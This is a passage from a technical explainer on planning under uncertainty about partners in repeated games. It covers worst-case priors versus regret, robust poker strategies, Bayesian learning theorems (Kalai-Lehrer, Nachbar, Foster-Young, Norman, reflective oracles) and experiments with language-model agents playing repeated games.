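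The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, shows that the payoff under optimal play is the same whether the planner or nature chooses first, provided that each chooses a probability distribution over finitely many options and the payoff is linear in each distribution. This holds even though the side that chooses second can respond to the other's choice. Nature could pick the single partner against which the planner's policy does worst, or the planner could tailor its policy to the prior.

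A game with finitely many partners and a fixed number of rounds meets these conditions. There are finitely many deterministic policies d, and a randomised policy amounts to a set of probabilities φ(d) over them. Its expected payoff is

Σ over d and m of φ(d) × b(m) × U(d, m)

which is linear in φ and in b. The game therefore has a value, a payoff that the planner can guarantee and that nature can prevent it from exceeding. The worst-case prior is the one with which nature holds the planner to that value.

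The worst-case prior is the value of p at which the best policy's expected payoff is lowest. In the ten-round game, both policies' expected payoffs rise with p, so the lowest point is at p = 0. This prior puts all its weight on the defector, so the planner defects, and the value is 10 points.

The planner could also try to limit its regret compared with the best policy for the partner it meets.

| Planner's first move | Regret against grim trigger | Regret against the defector |
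|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0 | 1 |
| Defect | 18 | 0 |

If the planner cooperates first with probability x, its expected regret is 18(1 − x) against grim trigger and x against the defector. The maximum regret is lowest when the two are equal, at x = 18/19, where both are 18/19, or about 0.95 points. The worst-case prior for regret makes both openings equally bad, so if p is the probability of grim trigger, 18p = 1 − p and p = 1/19. This is also the threshold at which the best plan switches, and the prior at which the planner would gain most from learning its partner's type in advance.

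The previous section's linear-programme prior gave grim trigger a probability of 18/19 because it treated the planner's side of this game as a belief about the partner. Neither worst-case prior is the maximum-entropy prior, which would give grim trigger a probability of 1/2. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that worst-case and maximum-entropy priors generally differ when an agent interacts with what it is learning about.

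A best response to the worst-case prior doesn't always achieve the guarantee. At p = 1/19, always defecting is also a best response, but it has a regret of 18 points against a grim trigger player. Only the mixture keeps regret below one point against both partners. A planner that can't randomise should cooperate first, which limits its regret to one point.

### Utility or regret

Worst-case utility and worst-case regret lead to nearly opposite plans in the same game, even when the planner's set of priors runs only from 2% to 20%. The planner defects if it maximises its lowest expected payoff, but still cooperates first with probability 18/19 if it minimises its highest expected regret.

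Maximizing worst-case utility means focusing on the partner with the lowest payoffs, such as a defector, even though the planner can do little to improve the outcome with that partner. Minimizing worst-case regret means focusing instead on the partner with whom a wrong choice loses the most.

Suppose a sponsor gives the planner a bonus of 22 points whenever it meets a defector, whatever the planner does. Its totals against the defector become 31 for cooperating first and 32 for defecting. To maximise its worst-case payoff, the planner now cooperates first with probability x = 18/19, which makes 14 + 18x and 32 − x equal. The bonus reverses the planner's plan even though its choices can't affect the bonus, and its regrets stay the same.

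*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) objects to worst-case loss because of this sensitivity to constant terms, and therefore recommends regret instead. The problem doesn't arise with only one prior. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) explains that a perfectly informed agent's payoff is then the same constant for every policy, so minimising regret is equivalent to maximising payoff. With several priors, that constant differs between priors.

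If the list includes a partner that leaves the planner with nothing whatever it does, the worst-case prior puts all its weight on that partner, and every policy has the same worst-case utility. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, avoid this by assuming that the planner can affect its payoff with every partner. The assumption doesn't remove the bias towards bad partners, however. The unconditional defector satisfies it, because the planner can get anything from 0 to 10 points with that partner, and the worst-case prior still puts all its weight there.

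Villin and colleagues suggest using worst-case utility when the agent's utility must never fall below some level, as in surgery. If the planner needed 10 points to survive, it would be right to defect. Regret suits a planner that can tolerate a small loss and wants to avoid missing a large gain. But calculating regret requires finding the best response to every partner on the list, which can take a great deal of computation.

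### Training against the worst mix of partners

Villin and colleagues let an adversary choose the mix of training partners. Their algorithm, gradient descent-ascent, starts with equal weights on all partners. At each step, it measures the policy's payoff with each partner, shifts weight towards partners with whom that payoff is low (or regret is high), and adjusts the policy to increase its payoff under the current weights.

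They first tested the method on a three-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 4 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. When only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The nine training partners included tit for tat, an unconditional defector and a player that cooperates until the other player defects. A policy could also meet a copy of itself. The test partners were 512 random variations on the training partners.

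The second test was a cooking game from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent tasks. In the game, two cooks share a kitchen and each get 20 points for every soup they deliver. Villin and colleagues trained ten partners with different degrees of selfishness and risk aversion, and another ten for testing.

They compared their method with three others. One gave every partner equal weight, one trained the policy only with copies of itself (self-play), and one trained it with its own past versions, which they call fictitious play. The table shows the results with the test partners.

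| Training method | Dilemma: average payoff | Dilemma: lowest payoff | Dilemma: highest regret | Cooking: average payoff | Cooking: lowest payoff | Cooking: highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case utility | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 |
| Worst-case regret | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 |
| Equal weights | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 |
| Fictitious play | 6.33 | 0.56 | 9.96 | 152.2 | 16.7 | 369.7 |
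| Self-play | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 | 117.4 | 6.7 | 367.5 |
| None (random actions) | 7.47 | 2.18 | 5.20 | 32.2 | 0.0 | 445.0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each worst-case method did best on its own measure. But the policy trained for worst-case utility had a higher maximum regret than random play. It mostly defects, and two copies that always defect get 3 points each instead of the 12 they could have had.

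Villin and colleagues also found that this policy had not learned how to respond to a cooperative partner, because the adversary had exposed it to little except defection. A policy can maximize worst-case utility without learning this. In the ten-round game, a planner could defect first, waste four rounds cooperating with a grim trigger player it had already provoked, and still get 10 points, which is enough to satisfy the criterion.

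In the cooking game, worst-case training did better than equal weights on every measure. The gap was wider still with Melting Pot's own test partners, where the lowest payoff was 224.9 for worst-case utility and 106.3 for equal weights. But the experiment can't separate the effect of a better prior from that of better training. With the training partners, the policy trained on equal weights averaged 209.7 points and the one trained for worst-case utility averaged 266.9. The best policy for equal weights has, by definition, the highest possible average with those partners, so training on equal weights must have stopped well short of the optimum. Villin and colleagues suggest that the shifting weights in worst-case training acted as a curriculum that made learning easier.

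They also proved a guarantee for partners outside the training set. Measure the distance between two partners by adding up the differences between their action probabilities in the situation where they differ most. If every possible partner is within ε of some training partner, the policy's worst-case payoff is lower than in training by at most

ε × T² × r ÷ 2

where T is the number of rounds and r is the largest payoff in a round. For regret, the limit is twice as large. In their prisoner's dilemma, ε was 0.5, so the limit was 0.5 × 9 × 5 ÷ 2 = 11.25 points. The worst-case payoff in training was only 3, so the guarantee says nothing. In the ten-round game, a limit of one point would require an ε of 0.004, which allows two partners' chances of cooperating to differ by at most 0.2 percentage points.

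### Staying close to a prediction

A planner usually has some idea of what its partner is like, but planning for the worst case over all priors ignores it. Villin and colleagues mention that one could restrict the worst case to priors within a distance ε of the planner's own. Suppose the planner thinks 20% of partners play grim trigger, but could be wrong by up to ε in either direction. If it maximises its worst-case payoff, it cooperates first as long as 0.2 − ε is above 1/19, which means ε must be below about 0.147. The planner then has to choose ε, but that may be easier than defending an exact prior.

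Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling developed a similar compromise for poker in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007). Their restricted Nash response is a player's best strategy when its opponent follows a given model with probability w and is otherwise free to play anything. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes this as a game that begins with a random draw only the opponent sees. The draw decides whether the opponent must follow the model or can respond freely to the player's strategy. At w = 1 the player plays a best response to the model, and at w = 0 it plays an equilibrium strategy.

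In the ten-round game, if the model is grim trigger, a free partner harms the planner most by defecting in every round. The planner should therefore cooperate first if w is above 1/19.

A strategy's exploitability is the most that an opponent who knows the strategy can win from it, beyond the value of the game. Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy wins more against the model than a restricted Nash response without also being more exploitable. The free opponent already exploits the player as much as possible, so any strategy that is no more exploitable would do at least as well against that opponent. If it also won more against the model, it would do better overall, and the player would have chosen it instead.

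They tested the idea on two-player limit Texas hold'em with eight poker programs. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, where folding every hand loses 750. A near-equilibrium program averaged 56 against the field. Best responses to models of the other seven programs beat the opponents they were designed for, but averaged between −148 and 3 against the field. Restricted Nash responses, with w set so that exploitability was about 100, averaged between 43 and 78.

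Against the weakest program, A60, the best response won 2,170, the restricted response 582 and the near-equilibrium program 93. The best response to A60 lost as much as 701 to other programs, while the restricted response never lost more than 45, which makes it much safer for a player whose model might be wrong. The benefit over playing the near-equilibrium strategy was more modest, since three of the seven restricted responses had lower averages than that strategy.

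A designer still has to choose w. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) choose it from data. Their program models only those departures from equilibrium that it has confirmed statistically, and tries higher values of w as the evidence allows. Before playing a strategy, the program calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against it, and discards the strategy if that amount exceeds the user's limit. An inaccurate model can then reduce the program's winnings but can't push its expected losses beyond the limit.

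In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, w = 0.5 achieved 46% of the gain of a full best response to one opponent, with 6% of its exploitability. Tossing a coin between the equilibrium strategy and the best response was much more exploitable, at 2.04 compared with 0.15 for Li and Huang's method. Their check searches the whole game tree, so for now it suits only small games.

These poker methods start from a model of one particular opponent. In *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025) study games in which every player guards against small departures from what the others are expected to do. In their strategically robust equilibrium, each player chooses the best strategy for the worst case within distance ε of the others' equilibrium strategies. This is a Nash equilibrium when ε is zero, and when ε is large enough, each player maximises its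 worst-case payoff against anything the others might do.

Their main example is an autonomous vehicle approaching a family at the roadside. The vehicle can maintain its speed, slow down or stop, and the family can wait or cross. In one Nash equilibrium, the vehicle maintains its speed and the family waits, but the vehicle loses 50 points if the family crosses. This equilibrium disappears once ε reaches 3%. When ε is between 11% and 65%, the only robust equilibrium is for the vehicle to slow down and the family to wait, which is not a Nash equilibrium. From 66%, the vehicle stops and the family still waits. *Strategically Robust Aggregative Games* (2026) extends the approach to games in which each player's cost depends on all players' combined actions.

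### Pessimism and the choice of partners

Critics most often complain that worst-case planning is too pessimistic, because real partners rarely try to harm the planner. If half of all partners play grim trigger, a planner that defects to guard against a defector scores one point more in the worst case but 8.5 points less on average.

A planner can reduce this pessimism by minimising regret or by using a smaller set of priors. Lanzetti and colleagues add that caution can sometimes raise everyone's payoffs. In one of their games, two players each decide whether to contribute to a public good. A contributor always gets 0.6, and a player who does not contribute gets 1 if the other contributes and 0 otherwise. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each contributes with probability 0.6 and expects 0.6. If each allows for the other's probability being lower by ε, both contribute with probability 0.6 +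 ε, and each expects

(0.6 + ε) × (1 − ε)

which is 0.64 when ε is 0.2. At 0.4, both always contribute and the gain is gone. The benefit depends on both players being cautious, and it doesn't appear in every game. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players defect however cautious they are.

A harder objection is that the answer depends on which partners the planner lists, however unlikely they are. Suppose the planner adds a partner that defects in round one, then for the rest of the game cooperates if the planner also defected in round one and defects if it cooperated. Defecting throughout earns 46 points against this partner, and cooperating first earns at most 9, so cooperating first has a regret of 37. To minimise its worst-case regret, the planner has to set 18(1 − x) equal to 37x, so x, its probability of cooperating first, falls from 95% to 33%. With an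 ordinary prior, the planner could have given this partner a tiny probability and kept cooperating.

Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025) met the same problem in *ROTATE* when they trained an adversary to generate teammates that cause high regret. Without restrictions, such an adversary learns to produce saboteurs, which work well with one particular partner and ruin the task for anyone else. In over a third of the possible situations in a small test game, teammates trained this way almost always chose to sabotage.

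To fix this, they rewarded the adversary for producing teammates with which some partner could still do well from every situation that came up in training. This nearly eliminated sabotage, and the resulting agent had the highest average score with unfamiliar teammates on five of six tasks. A method that trained for worst-case payoff did best on the sixth, a kitchen in which each cook can work alone, but worst of all the methods on two tasks in which teammates have to coordinate.

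Ruling out incompetent teammates is sensible when everyone shares a goal, but it requires the designer to judge which partners are realistic, much as choosing a prior does. In the ten-round game, the same test might rule out grim trigger players, because no partner can do well with one after provoking it. An agent trained without such players would not learn to avoid provoking them.

A planner with a set of priors may also abandon a good plan halfway through. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) points out that the best policy before any observations can differ from the one the planner would choose after updating every prior in the set. Suppose the planner knows that half of all partners play grim trigger. An informant tells it whether its next partner does, but the chance that the informant is right could be anywhere from 1% to 99%.

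Before hearing the report, the planner's best policy is to ignore it and cooperate, which guarantees an expected 20.5 points. After either report, the probability of grim trigger could be as low as 1%. In that worst case, cooperating is worth 9.23 points and defecting 10.04, so the planner defects whatever the informant says and averages 12 points. A planner with a single prior never has this problem. A robust planner can avoid it by choosing its whole policy before the game and keeping to it, even when a different move looks better under its updated priors.

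## When learning overrides the prior

A planner's choice of prior matters less if experience will correct its forecasts. Experience does so under fairly weak conditions when the partner follows one of the models in the prior. It is much harder to show that several planners can learn about one another at the same time, because each one's partner is also learning.

### Merging of opinions

The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the basic result in 1962. Suppose that every event to which the planner gives probability zero really does have probability zero, a condition called absolute continuity. Then, with probability one, the planner's forecasts of the whole future become arbitrarily close to the true probabilities as it observes more. Statisticians call this merging of opinions.

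A prior satisfies the condition if it contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the policy the partner really uses. If this probability is w, the planner's total log-loss exceeds that of the true model by at most ln(1/w) on average, for the same reason as with the Solomonoff prior. (Natural logarithms are simpler here than bits.) Let d_t be the gap between the planner's forecast that its partner will cooperate in round t and the true probability. A gap of d_t adds at least 2d_t² to the expected excess, so

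expected value of Σ d_t² ≤ ½ × ln(1/w)

If w is 1%, the right-hand side is 2.3, so the forecast can be off by more than 0.1 in at most 230 rounds on average, even in an endless game. Halving w raises this limit by only about 35 rounds, so the exact weights in a prior hardly matter for long-run forecasts.

A planner can also forecast the next move well when its prior lacks a grain of truth. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability 0.7 in every round, and the planner has a flat prior over that probability. This prior gives zero probability to exactly 0.7, and therefore to a long-run cooperation rate of exactly 0.7. The partner's actual behavior produces that rate with probability one, so absolute continuity fails. The planner's forecast for the next round still approaches 0.7.

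Sandroni and Werlang (1995), in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, point out that absolute continuity is a harmless assumption in a game with a fixed number of rounds, where it only ensures that players can apply Bayes' rule. It is more demanding in an endless game because it also covers events that nobody could observe in finite time.

### From accurate forecasts to equilibrium

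In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied what happens when every player learns in this way. Their players repeat a game forever, know their own payoffs, and best-respond to their beliefs about the others' policies. If those beliefs are compatible with the policies actually used, the players eventually forecast one another accurately and play a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, or something very close to one. A grain of truth in the beliefs is enough to make them compatible.

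Opinions merge, so each player's forecast of what will happen under its own policy becomes nearly correct. Each player best-responds to that forecast, so its policy is nearly the best available if its beliefs about the alternative policies are also right.

Those beliefs may be wrong, because a player may never see how the others would respond to moves it doesn't make. The third step is to imagine a different set of policies, in which the others respond to any move a player never makes as that player expects them to. The players still make the same moves, but each player's policy is now a best response to the others'. The players therefore make the moves of a Nash equilibrium, even if their full original policies do not form one.

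Kalai and Lehrer also concluded that if players who don't know one another's payoffs play an equilibrium of a repeated version of Harsanyi's Bayesian game, they eventually play an equilibrium of the real game, as if they had known the payoffs all along.

The theorem concerns eventual play, so it doesn't limit what players lose before they have learned. It also leaves open which equilibrium they reach. In an endless version of the prisoner's dilemma where each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, a planner that cooperates with a grim trigger player earns a total of 30 points, and one that defects from the start earns 14. Against an unconditional defector, the planner earns 9 points if it cooperates only in the first round and 10 if it always defects. It should therefore start by cooperating if it gives grim trigger a probability above 1/17, or about 5.9%.

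Suppose two planners meet, and each gives its partner a 5% chance of playing grim trigger and a 95% chance of always defecting. Both defect in every round, so each is right about its partner and earns 10 points. If both start at 7% instead, both cooperate in every round and earn 30 points each. Each behaves like a grim trigger player, which the other thought possible. In both pairs, the planners' priors have a grain of truth, and the planners forecast perfectly after one round and play a Nash equilibrium, but the second pair earns three times as much as the first. If a planner that starts at 5% meets one that starts at 7%, the first provokes the second by defecting and earns 14 points when it could have earned 30.

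### The best response that the prior leaves out

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem assumes that the prior contains a grain of truth. The economist John Nachbar showed why, in many games, making the prior broader does not guarantee this.

No prior lets an agent learn to forecast every possible partner. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) gives a simple proof. For any method of forecasting whether a partner will go left or right, there is a possible partner that always goes left when the method gives left a probability of 1/2 or less, and always goes right otherwise. The forecast is then wrong by at least 1/2 in every round. The question is whether players can act in their own best interest without using policies that their partners cannot learn to forecast.

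An example in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) shows how hard this is. Each player is certain that the other chooses heads with some fixed probability q in every round, regardless of past play. Neither knows q, but each has a prior spread smoothly over all values from 0 to 1. These beliefs seem reasonable because they rule out no value of q, and each player's forecasts would become accurate if the other did use a fixed q.

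The two players now play matching pennies. Each shows heads or tails, and the matcher wins a point from the other player if the coins match and loses one if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, both choose at random with equal probabilities. But a player with these beliefs chooses at random only when exactly indifferent. Otherwise, the matcher shows the face it thinks the other player is more likely to show, and the other player shows the opposite of the face it thinks the matcher is more likely to show.

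Each player's choices therefore depend on the history, which the other player has ruled out. This is a form of fictitious play, and in matching pennies the long-run frequencies of heads and tails approach one half. Each player's forecast also approaches one half, but its opponent is almost always certain to show a particular face, so the forecasts stay wrong by about 1/2 forever. Nachbar remarks that it is as if each player were sure of being more sophisticated than the other.

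The general theorem concerns the set of policies that players consider possible. Nachbar wants this set to have three properties:

- Learnability: each player learns to forecast any policy in the other's set.
- Consistency: each player has a best response, or nearly one, in its own set.
- Diversity: if one player's set contains a deterministic policy, the other's set contains policies that copy it, reverse it, or translate its actions in any other simple way.

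In a large class of games, no beliefs satisfy learnability, diversity and consistency together. The proof pairs each policy with what Nachbar calls its evil twin. If the matcher follows a deterministic policy, the twin always shows the opposite face from the matcher, so the matcher loses a point in every round. The twin is in the other player's set, by diversity, so learnability implies that the matcher would come to forecast the twin's moves. It would then see that it could win every round by changing its own. The policy therefore can't be a best response for a matcher that thinks it might face the twin. The same is true of every other deterministic policy in the matcher's set, so consistency fails.

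Randomising doesn't solve the problem. A randomised policy is a best response only if every deterministic policy it might produce is also a best response, and Nachbar's conditions require the set to include at least one of those deterministic policies. The 2003 version of the theorem also covers players who accept a nearly optimal policy.

The consequences are easiest to see for sets that limit complexity, such as all policies that remember at most the last ten rounds, or all policies that a finite program can carry out. A prior can be broad enough to learn every policy in such a set. But a planner's best response must use what the planner has learned, and in these games that makes the response too complex to belong to the set. A simplicity prior over all computable policies also leaves out the policy of the agent that plans with it, because that policy is not computable.

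Nachbar argues that asking players to be open-minded cannot guarantee that they learn, but not that learning must fail. To forecast well and also act optimally, players need priors that exclude a suitable set of policies before the game begins, which already requires some coordination between them.

### Rational players who cannot forecast each other

Nachbar's theorem leaves open whether a carefully chosen prior, or a method other than Bayes' rule, would do better. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), by the economists Dean Foster and Peyton Young, shows that in some games no prior or method would do better.

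Foster and Young start from matching pennies but add a small random amount to each payoff before play begins. Both players know the distribution of these amounts, but each sees only the amounts added to its own payoffs, so each is slightly unsure of the other's. They then play the resulting game forever. In an informal version, the players win ice cream cones and milkshakes instead of dollars, and neither knows how much the other likes them.

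The argument is simplest for players who care only about the current round. If the matcher is certain to show heads and the other player forecasts this, the other player will show tails. If the matcher forecasts that, it will show tails instead. The two players therefore can't both forecast accurately unless at least one of them randomises.

A rational player randomises only if both faces give it exactly the same expected payoff. Suppose the matcher gets 1.02 for matching on heads instead of 1. It is then indifferent only if it forecasts heads with a probability of exactly 2/4.02, or about 0.4975. If its forecast is 0.4974, it shows tails for certain. Only finitely many histories can precede a given round, so each player has only finitely many possible forecasts in that round. The payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range, so the probability that any of these forecasts makes a player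 exactly indifferent is zero. Neither player ever randomises, and in every round at least one of them makes a bad forecast.

Patient players are harder to analyse because they might settle into a predictable pattern of threats and rewards. Foster and Young rule this out when the random amounts are small. One player's gain is then almost exactly the other's loss, so two players who forecast each other well can't both expect much more than zero from the rest of the game. If either became predictable, the other could win a point immediately and toss a coin from then on. So both players can forecast well only if they both randomise for many rounds in a row, which again requires an exact coincidence among their payoffs.

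The theorem holds for any prior, any way of learning from observed actions, and any degree of patience. For almost all payoffs, with probability one, at least one player never learns to forecast the other, meaning the average squared error of its forecasts doesn't shrink to zero. Play also fails to approach a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

This doesn't contradict Kalai and Lehrer. Foster and Young's payoffs come from a continuum, so there are uncountably many types of opponent, and no prior can give each of them positive probability. Failing to predict the opponent also need not lower a player's payoff much. A player that stopped forecasting and tossed a fair coin in every round would average about zero, which is roughly what it would get in equilibrium. An accurate prior matters much less to a planner in a game of pure conflict than in the prisoner's dilemma.

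### Learning only what optimal players do

Twenty years later, Thomas Norman argued in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (2022) that Nachbar had asked for more than learning requires. Norman requires players to learn to forecast only the play that results when everyone acts nearly optimally.

In Ann and Bob's game, each gets 3 if they play up and left, 1 if they play down and right, and 0 otherwise. Suppose Ann always plays up. Her evil twin is a Bob who always plays right, so both get nothing. If Bob had learned to forecast Ann, he would play left. Norman therefore sees no reason why Ann's prior must allow her to learn about a Bob who harms himself forever.

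In matching pennies, by contrast, a player gains by being an evil twin, an opponent Norman calls an "evil genius". The conflict between learning and optimising remains.

Comparing three payoffs for each player shows which games have which problem. The first is the most the player can guarantee with a single fixed action, and the second is the most it can guarantee by randomising. The third is the most it can get from a fixed action if the opponent plays a best response to that action, with ties broken against the player.

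| Game | Guaranteed by a fixed action | Guaranteed by randomising | Fixed action, opponent best-responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Ann and Bob's game | 0 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nachbar's theorem applies when the first number is below the second for both players. It covers matching pennies and Ann and Bob's game but not the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is always better in a single round. Norman's weaker requirement leads to an impossibility only when the third number is below the second and the players are impatient enough. Of the three games, only matching pennies has a third number below the second.

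Norman also proved that when players act nearly optimally under their beliefs and learn to forecast the resulting play, they eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium. One of Norman's examples shows that suitable beliefs can exist. Two players repeat a coordination game, and both know that neither remembers more than a certain number of rounds. Each has a uniform prior over all the policies possible within that limit. If the limit is high enough, there are nearly optimal policies under which the players eventually choose matching actions and keep doing so. The proof requires both players to know a specific limit, not just that memory is finite.

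Even the beliefs in Nachbar's example let the players learn to predict each other in Ann and Bob's game. If both players start with a flat prior over the other's fixed probabilities, Ann thinks Bob will go left with probability 1/2, which is above her threshold of 1/4, so she plays up. Bob goes left for the same reason. After ten rounds, each gives the other's next move a probability of 11/12. The forecasts keep improving because both players do use a fixed probability, namely 1.

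But even when agents learn, the prior can still determine which equilibrium they reach. If Ann and Bob had each started with one pseudo-count for the better equilibrium and four for the worse one, each would have given the other a 0.2 probability of playing their part in the better one. They would then have settled on down and right, and their forecasts would have been just as accurate in the long run, but they would have earned a third of the payoff.

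### Models that contain their own planners

The other way around Nachbar's theorem is to find a broad set of policies that also contains the best responses of planners whose prior is over that set. For a long time, researchers knew only small examples. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes one for the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each policy in the set cooperates until some round t or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and defects from then on. The set includes unconditional defection (t = 0) and grim trigger (t = ∞). For any prior over this set, a planner's best response is also in the set. This is no longer true if tit for tat is added.

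Leike and colleagues built a much larger set with a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether a given program, on a given input, outputs 1 with probability above some number p. The oracle returns yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. The program in question may also query the oracle, so two planners can each query it about what the other will do without an endless regress.

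The oracle avoids paradox because it may answer at random when the probability it is queried about exactly equals the threshold p. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. A definite yes or no would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly 1/2 and the random answer is consistent.

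The set consists of all policies that a program can carry out using such an oracle. It includes every computable policy and the best responses of planners with any reasonable prior over the set. There are only countably many programs, so a prior can give each policy a positive probability. Every planner that uses such a prior then has a grain of truth about every other.

The 2016 paper concentrated on unknown games and did not fully prove the result for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) completed the proof. It showed that Bayesian planners with beliefs over this set approach a Nash equilibrium in any known repeated game that a computer can describe, including matching pennies. The planners have no reason of their own to randomise, but the oracle's random answers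 produce the necessary mixture. Foster and Young's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers almost all payoffs in a continuous range, and the payoffs that a program can compute are a countable exception.

If the planners don't know the game either, a grain of truth is no longer enough to ensure that they converge to equilibrium. A Bayesian planner that expects exploration to risk a permanent loss may never explore enough to learn otherwise, as with a dogmatic prior. Leike and colleagues proved that agents using Thompson sampling do explore enough and converge to approximate equilibrium even in unknown games. But like optimistic agents, they may do lasting damage before they converge.

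No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly. A program can produce approximations that converge to one, but nobody can tell at any stage how close the latest approximation is.

A more fundamental problem is that all the players must consult the same oracle. Suppose Ann's program queries whether Bob's will go left with a probability above one quarter, and plays up if the answer is yes and down if it is no. Bob's program queries whether Ann's will play up with a probability above one quarter, and goes left if the answer is yes and right if it is no. An oracle that answers yes to both queries is consistent, because Ann then plays up and Bob goes left. An oracle that answers no to both is also consistent, because Ann then plays down and Bob goes right. But if Ann consults the first oracle and Bob the second, Ann plays up, Bob goes right, and both get nothing.

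Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting a fixed point, known to all the players, of their beliefs about one another. Nachbar thought learning would have to assume this kind of coordination before the game. The construction proves that a broad set of mutually consistent beliefs exists, which many had doubted. It is much less useful to a planner meeting a stranger, because the stranger has no reason to share the planner's oracle.

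### Agents that sample from their beliefs

The theorems so far mostly assume planners that calculate exact or nearly exact best responses. Language models don't appear to do this. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, argues that they behave more like agents that draw one hypothesis about their partner from the posterior and then respond to it, as in Thompson sampling.

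Kang first limits what such an agent loses by its own lights. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the posterior gives model m a probability of b(m). Compared with the best plan for the whole posterior, the agent's expected loss is at most

1 − Σ b(m)²

This limit is the probability that two independent draws from the posterior differ. If the agent draws the true model, its plan is the best available, and otherwise it loses at most 1. With two models at 90% and 10%, the limit is 0.18. At 99% and 1%, it is about 0.02, so the loss from sampling approaches zero as the agent becomes sure which model fits its partner.

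The result in the limit doesn't guarantee a good first move. In the ten-round game, an exact planner that gives grim trigger a probability of 6% should cooperate first. An agent that instead samples a model from the same prior will do so only 6% of the time. Against a grim trigger player, the sampling agent scores 15.1 points on average, compared with 32 for the exact planner.

Kang proves that agents of this kind eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game. The proof has several conditions:

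- Each agent chooses among a finite list of models, and the partner's true policy is on the list.
- As play continues, the agent rules out every model that would call for a different plan from the true one.
- The agent carries out the whole plan that it selects.
- The game is not one of those, such as matching pennies, in which Norman's impossibility remains.

The first condition, the grain of truth, is a strong assumption here. The partner also samples and learns, so a list of simple fixed strategies contains its true policy only if the partner behaves exactly like one of them from the start.

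Kang also considers agents that forecast only the next move and respond to it. Under similar conditions, these agents reach an equilibrium of the single-round game, such as mutual defection, but they cannot find cooperation that depends on future rewards and punishments.

To test these predictions, Kang had copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight language model, play five repeated games against each other. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, these were:

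- the battle of the sexes, in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes;
- a promotion game, in which two firms can take turns to offer discounts;
- a samaritan game, in which a helper supports someone who can work or shirk;
- a lemons game, in which a seller chooses the quality of a product and a buyer decides whether to buy it.

Each game lasted at least 200 rounds and then continued with probability 0.75 after every round. Kang ran each condition 20 times and scored rounds 190 to 200.

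The model chose its actions in one of three ways. In the direct method, it named an action with its usual reasoning switched off. In the second method, it predicted the partner's next action and then chose its own. In the sampling method, it picked the partner's likely strategy from a list. A procedure then simulated several possible replies and selected the one with the highest payoff.

Kang first counted how often the players' actions fitted any equilibrium of either a single round or the repeated game. All three methods scored 100% in every game, except that the direct method scored 0% in the lemons game. This test is easy to pass, since two players who always defect in the prisoner's dilemma score 100%.

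For a harder test, Kang described a cooperative pattern in the prompt and told the agents to expect their partner to follow it. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the players cooperate, but a player who is exploited defects for three rounds before forgiving. In another version, the agents also had to learn the payoffs from noisy private observations. The table shows how often the players' actions matched the cooperative pattern.

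| Game | Direct, known payoffs | Forecast first, known payoffs | Sampling, known payoffs | Direct, unknown payoffs | Forecast first, unknown payoffs | Sampling, unknown payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 78.6% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% | 15.0% | 72.7% |
| Promotion | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3.6% | 75.9% |
| Samaritan | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 79.1% |
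| Lemons | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 75.0% |

The gap is large and consistent, and it fits the prediction that looking one move ahead is not enough to sustain cooperation. But only the sampling agents also had a procedure that simulated future rounds. Kang did not include an agent that planned ahead against its whole posterior, so the experiment can't separate the effect of sampling from that of planning.

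The agents also didn't have to overcome a bad prior, because both copies received the same description of how to cooperate and the same advice to expect cooperation, much as players with a shared oracle would. Kang therefore treats the harder test as evidence that the agents can carry out a cooperative plan once they hold favourable beliefs. A planner that meets an unfamiliar partner has to learn such beliefs, and the scores from round 190 onwards don't show how many points it would lose while learning them.

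## When observation never corrects the prior

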